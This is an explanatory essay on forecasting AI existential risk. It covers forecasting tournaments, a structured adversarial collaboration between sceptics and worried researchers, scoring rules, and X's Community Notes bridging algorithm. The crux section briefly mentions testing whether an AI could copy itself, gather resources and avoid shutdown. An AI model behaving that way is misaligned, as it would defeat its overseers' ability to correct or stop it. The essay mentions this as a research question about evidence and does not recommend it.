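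Older forecasts show a similar pattern for AI but a different one for other technologies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of these concerned AI's results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

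Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

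The people with the best scores did not agree about existential risk, and the correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. So far, then, a good record of predicting AI news is little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

### Why extinction can't be scored in time

A forecast about human extinction by 2100 may not be scored for decades, and a correct prediction of extinction is never scored. This also undermines the incentive to be honest, because forecasters can be paid only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of f receives a penalty of f², so forecasters minimise their penalty by saying 0 percent, whatever they believe.

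Survival would also do little to settle who was right. If humanity is still here in 2100, a 1 percent forecast of extinction will score 0.0001 and a 10 percent forecast will score 0.01. That is about the same as the difference in score between forecasts of 50 and 51 percent for an event that doesn't happen. Telling the two forecasters apart would require many comparable cases, and human survival provides only one.

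FRI's tournament used reciprocal scoring as a substitute for waiting to see whether long-range forecasts came true. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They earned more for predicting those answers accurately, and the organisers could calculate the scores immediately. In a post on the EA Forum, FRI and Rose Hadshar write that people who do well at this also tend to be accurate over short periods, but that nobody knows whether the same holds over decades. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters.

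That might mean that better judges are less worried, but reciprocal scoring may partly reward familiarity with the people being predicted. Superforecasters beat experts at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend on the format of the question. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds ("1 in …") than when they were asked for a percentage. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee said it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

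### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats. The organisers wanted participants to persuade each other as well as forecast accurately. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with prizes for good written explanations.

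| Median estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if people, rather than simply weighing the evidence, look for support for what they already believe, especially when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

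The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks only a system far more capable than today's could kill everyone would reasonably make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain away, though people on any side may assume others share their views.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that a single forecast had taken about 90 minutes and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the reasoning behind the forecast was forgotten. Another had wanted to call people and question their assumptions, and doubted that this could be done in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to one reader of the full report, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been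 unusually committed to their views. The experts also shared a social circle to some extent, since 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

Still, the two groups largely agreed about priorities. The organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats, and both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent can still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

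### Eight weeks of paid argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts had rarely met thoughtful sceptics. FRI ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to test these suspicions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The search for worried participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much work on AI safety and also paid for the project.

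The researchers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, so nobody earned more for being popular or for winning. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the worried participants. The sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran most of these calls and stepped in a few times when people became combative on the project's online forum.

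| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small convergence was only partly due to the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project had no control group, so it can't show how far similar people would have moved in those two months without taking part.

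At the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap that remained. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The worried participants thought that survival would require many things to go right, that nobody knows how to align a very capable system, and that competition makes companies careless.

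The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that sceptics would take such a demonstration far more seriously than a theoretical argument, while worried participants would relax somewhat if years passed without one. But on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on most AI capabilities, which people discuss constantly, turned out to be weak cruxes.

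The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, at 30 percent, and the worried participants put it at 40 percent. But they disagreed about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

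The disagreement rested on different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One commenter on the EA Forum suggested that they had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who has to make them.

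### Disagreement without a feed

These people weren't reading from an engagement-ranked feed, they could write as much as they wanted, and the organisers rewarded them for careful work. Their final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150, so much of the disagreement about existential risk would probably remain even if X changed how it ranks posts.

This doesn't rule out the platforms' influence. Some participants had formed their views over years of reading LessWrong or similar sites. Eight weeks of polite argument may not reverse the effects of years of selective reading, just as turning off X's ranking for seven weeks did not reverse its earlier effects on opinion. The researchers also picked people because they disagreed strongly, and a random sample of people interested in AI might have included more who were open to persuasion.

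One of the best cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted peers is a sign of new evidence. If so, a site that makes a group look more united or more extreme than it is could keep its members from changing their minds.

The format may reduce hostility more than it increases agreement. At the end, 13 of the 22 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and four were dissatisfied. The question measured general opinion of the other group rather than warmth, and Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen people who seemed collaborative. Even so, this is one of the few direct measurements of how people on opposite sides of this debate regard each other, and the opinions were much more favorable than insults like "cult" and "shill" would suggest.

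### How Community Notes picks a note

Community Notes requires much less of people than a tournament does. On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to a misleading post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that the software counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. The software keeps a note hidden until its score is high enough.

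An average of the ratings would favour whichever side had more raters. X instead uses a method known as bridging, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the programme's original title, set out the model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
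- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for everything else.
- f_u × f_n is the viewpoint term. It is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

The software estimates all these numbers from the pattern of ratings, without using anyone's stated political views. X then publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

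In an invented example, people of average leniency, each with a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5, rate two notes. The baseline is 0.3. One note is broadly helpful (i_n = 0.45) and barely partisan (f_n = 0.1). The other is not very helpful (i_n = 0.10) and strongly partisan (f_n = 0.8).

| | Rating from the + side | Rating from the − side | Average if 90% of raters are on the + side | Published? |
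|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful note | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Partisan note | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.72 | No |

When most raters share a viewpoint, a plain average hardly distinguishes a partisan note from one that both sides find helpful. The bridging model does, because it attributes the partisan note's popularity to the viewpoint term. Forums with agreement votes ask people to judge quality and agreement separately, whereas bridging infers the difference from who voted. Bridging also counts opponents' votes, unlike ranking by stated preference, which in Milli's audit mostly removed content from the other side that people disliked.

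The model pulls a note's score toward zero when it has few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose score would eventually settle at 0.60 therefore needs about 18 real ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.50 needs about 36. This protects the system from a handful of friends who upvote each other's notes. It also keeps good notes hidden when few people can judge them, which is likely to be common under technical posts about AI safety.

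### Accuracy, speed and spread

The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research that found notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be generally of good quality. Raters could check those claims against published medical evidence, but comparable evidence hardly exists for most claims about future AI. Volunteers are also more likely to write critical notes on posts by political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. The viewpoint term is meant to correct for this behaviour.

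Once a note appears, people seem to share and reply to the post considerably less. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, reports that reposts fall by nearly 50 percent and replies and quotes by more than 30 percent. But most proposed notes never appear. On 91 percent of posts for which somebody proposed a note, none reached helpful status.

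Notes that do appear are often late. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note appeared a median of 10.4 hours after the post and took another 7.2 hours to get a verdict. If a post has already received 80 percent of its reposts by then, a note that halves the rest prevents only 10 percent of the total. Coxon's first post got about 60 percent of its views within a day, so a note that took 18 hours would have missed much of the audience.

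Other users fact-check misleading posts on X much sooner than Community Notes contributors do. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that, among misleading posts that later got a note, more than 99 percent had a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote the note. These fact-checks appeared among many other replies.

AI may reduce the delay. X now lets AI programs propose notes, which people then rate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that one such program was the first to propose a note on 60 percent of the posts analyzed, and that its notes reached helpful status sooner. People are still needed as writers, since 41 percent of posts with a helpful note had none written by AI. On posts about the dangers of AI, some readers may distrust even a good note if an AI company's model wrote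 it.

Notes seem to inform readers but not to change what the corrected users post. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people whose posts received notes with people whose similar posts did not, for four weeks before and after the note appeared. The notes did not detectably reduce later misleading posts by the people corrected. Users with small followings often gain followers after a note. X refuses to pay for noted posts, but this matters only to users who earn money there. Likes, by contrast, did change what people posted in the experiments on moral outrage, perhaps because everyone who posts gets that feedback constantly and few ever get a note.

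### Notes on posts about AI

Nobody appears to have measured how notes perform on claims about AI risk. The nearest evidence is in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which found that about 11 percent of notes mention AI, compared with less than 1 percent of posts. These mentions are concentrated in notes where volunteers point out that an image or video is AI-generated. Such notes are useful, but they have little to do with whether AI will escape human control.

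A note could correct some claims in the AI risk debate just by linking to the original results. Examples include the false statement that Claude misbehaved in 96 percent of tested scenarios and Ruben Hassid's post about Apple's puzzle study. This would not work for Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, which is a forecast that no source can refute yet.

The viewpoint term may also fit this debate badly. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X gives each rater and note a position on only one dimension, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. That dimension probably reflects mainly party politics, while the camps in the AI debate cut across the parties. Suppose a misleading note attacks accelerationists, and both Democrats and Republicans who worry about AI rate it as helpful. The model would count this as agreement between opponents, and X might publish the note even though no accelerationist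 had agreed. X could fit a separate model to ratings of notes on AI posts, if there are enough ratings. The ratings and the selection software are public (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026), so outside researchers could try this first.

Opponents can also agree on something false. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. A note written that year saying that gold was at least five years away might have satisfied both groups, but it would have been wrong. Brier scores can catch errors that both sides share, which bridging can miss because it filters out only the claims that divide them.

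### What each setting costs

| | Scored forecasts | Structured disagreement | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for participants | At least 36 to 48 hours in the 2022 tournament | Median of 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for worried participants | Small for each rating |
| Wait for a result | Months to decades | Eight weeks | Typically most of a day, if a note appears at all |
| People taking part | 169 | 22 | About 1.5 million raters |
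| Main audience | Readers of forecasting reports | Readers of a long report | Anyone who sees the post |
| What it rewards | Accuracy | Effort and understanding opponents | Corrections that opposing sides accept |

The slow settings take a lot of time and money for what they change. Based on the median hours per participant, the 2023 project took about 1,200 hours of participants' time and narrowed the gap by five percentage points, partly because of outside events. At the tournament's rates, 100 people who finish would cost between $200,000 and $1 million. The organisers also got a list of what each side would accept as evidence and a set of forecasts that they can score in 2030, which a cheaper method would not have produced.

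Scored forecasting can take much less effort if people attach probabilities and dates to what they already post. Hubinger could have followed "more than 10 percent within the next decade" with a forecast for something observable by the end of 2027, and anyone could have calculated the score with one subtraction and one multiplication. But the writer would be risking their reputation. Someone who posts 7 percent may have to explain it, as Todd did, whereas someone who posts vague warnings or reassurances can never be shown to have been wrong. Unless readers give credit for making scorable forecasts, the people with the most followers have the least reason to start making them.

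Community Notes reaches far more people and requires far less effort from each, but it works only on posts that someone has flagged and claims that people can check today. It adds notes to individual posts without changing how X ranks posts in general, so it does nothing for a careful forecast that needs no correction.
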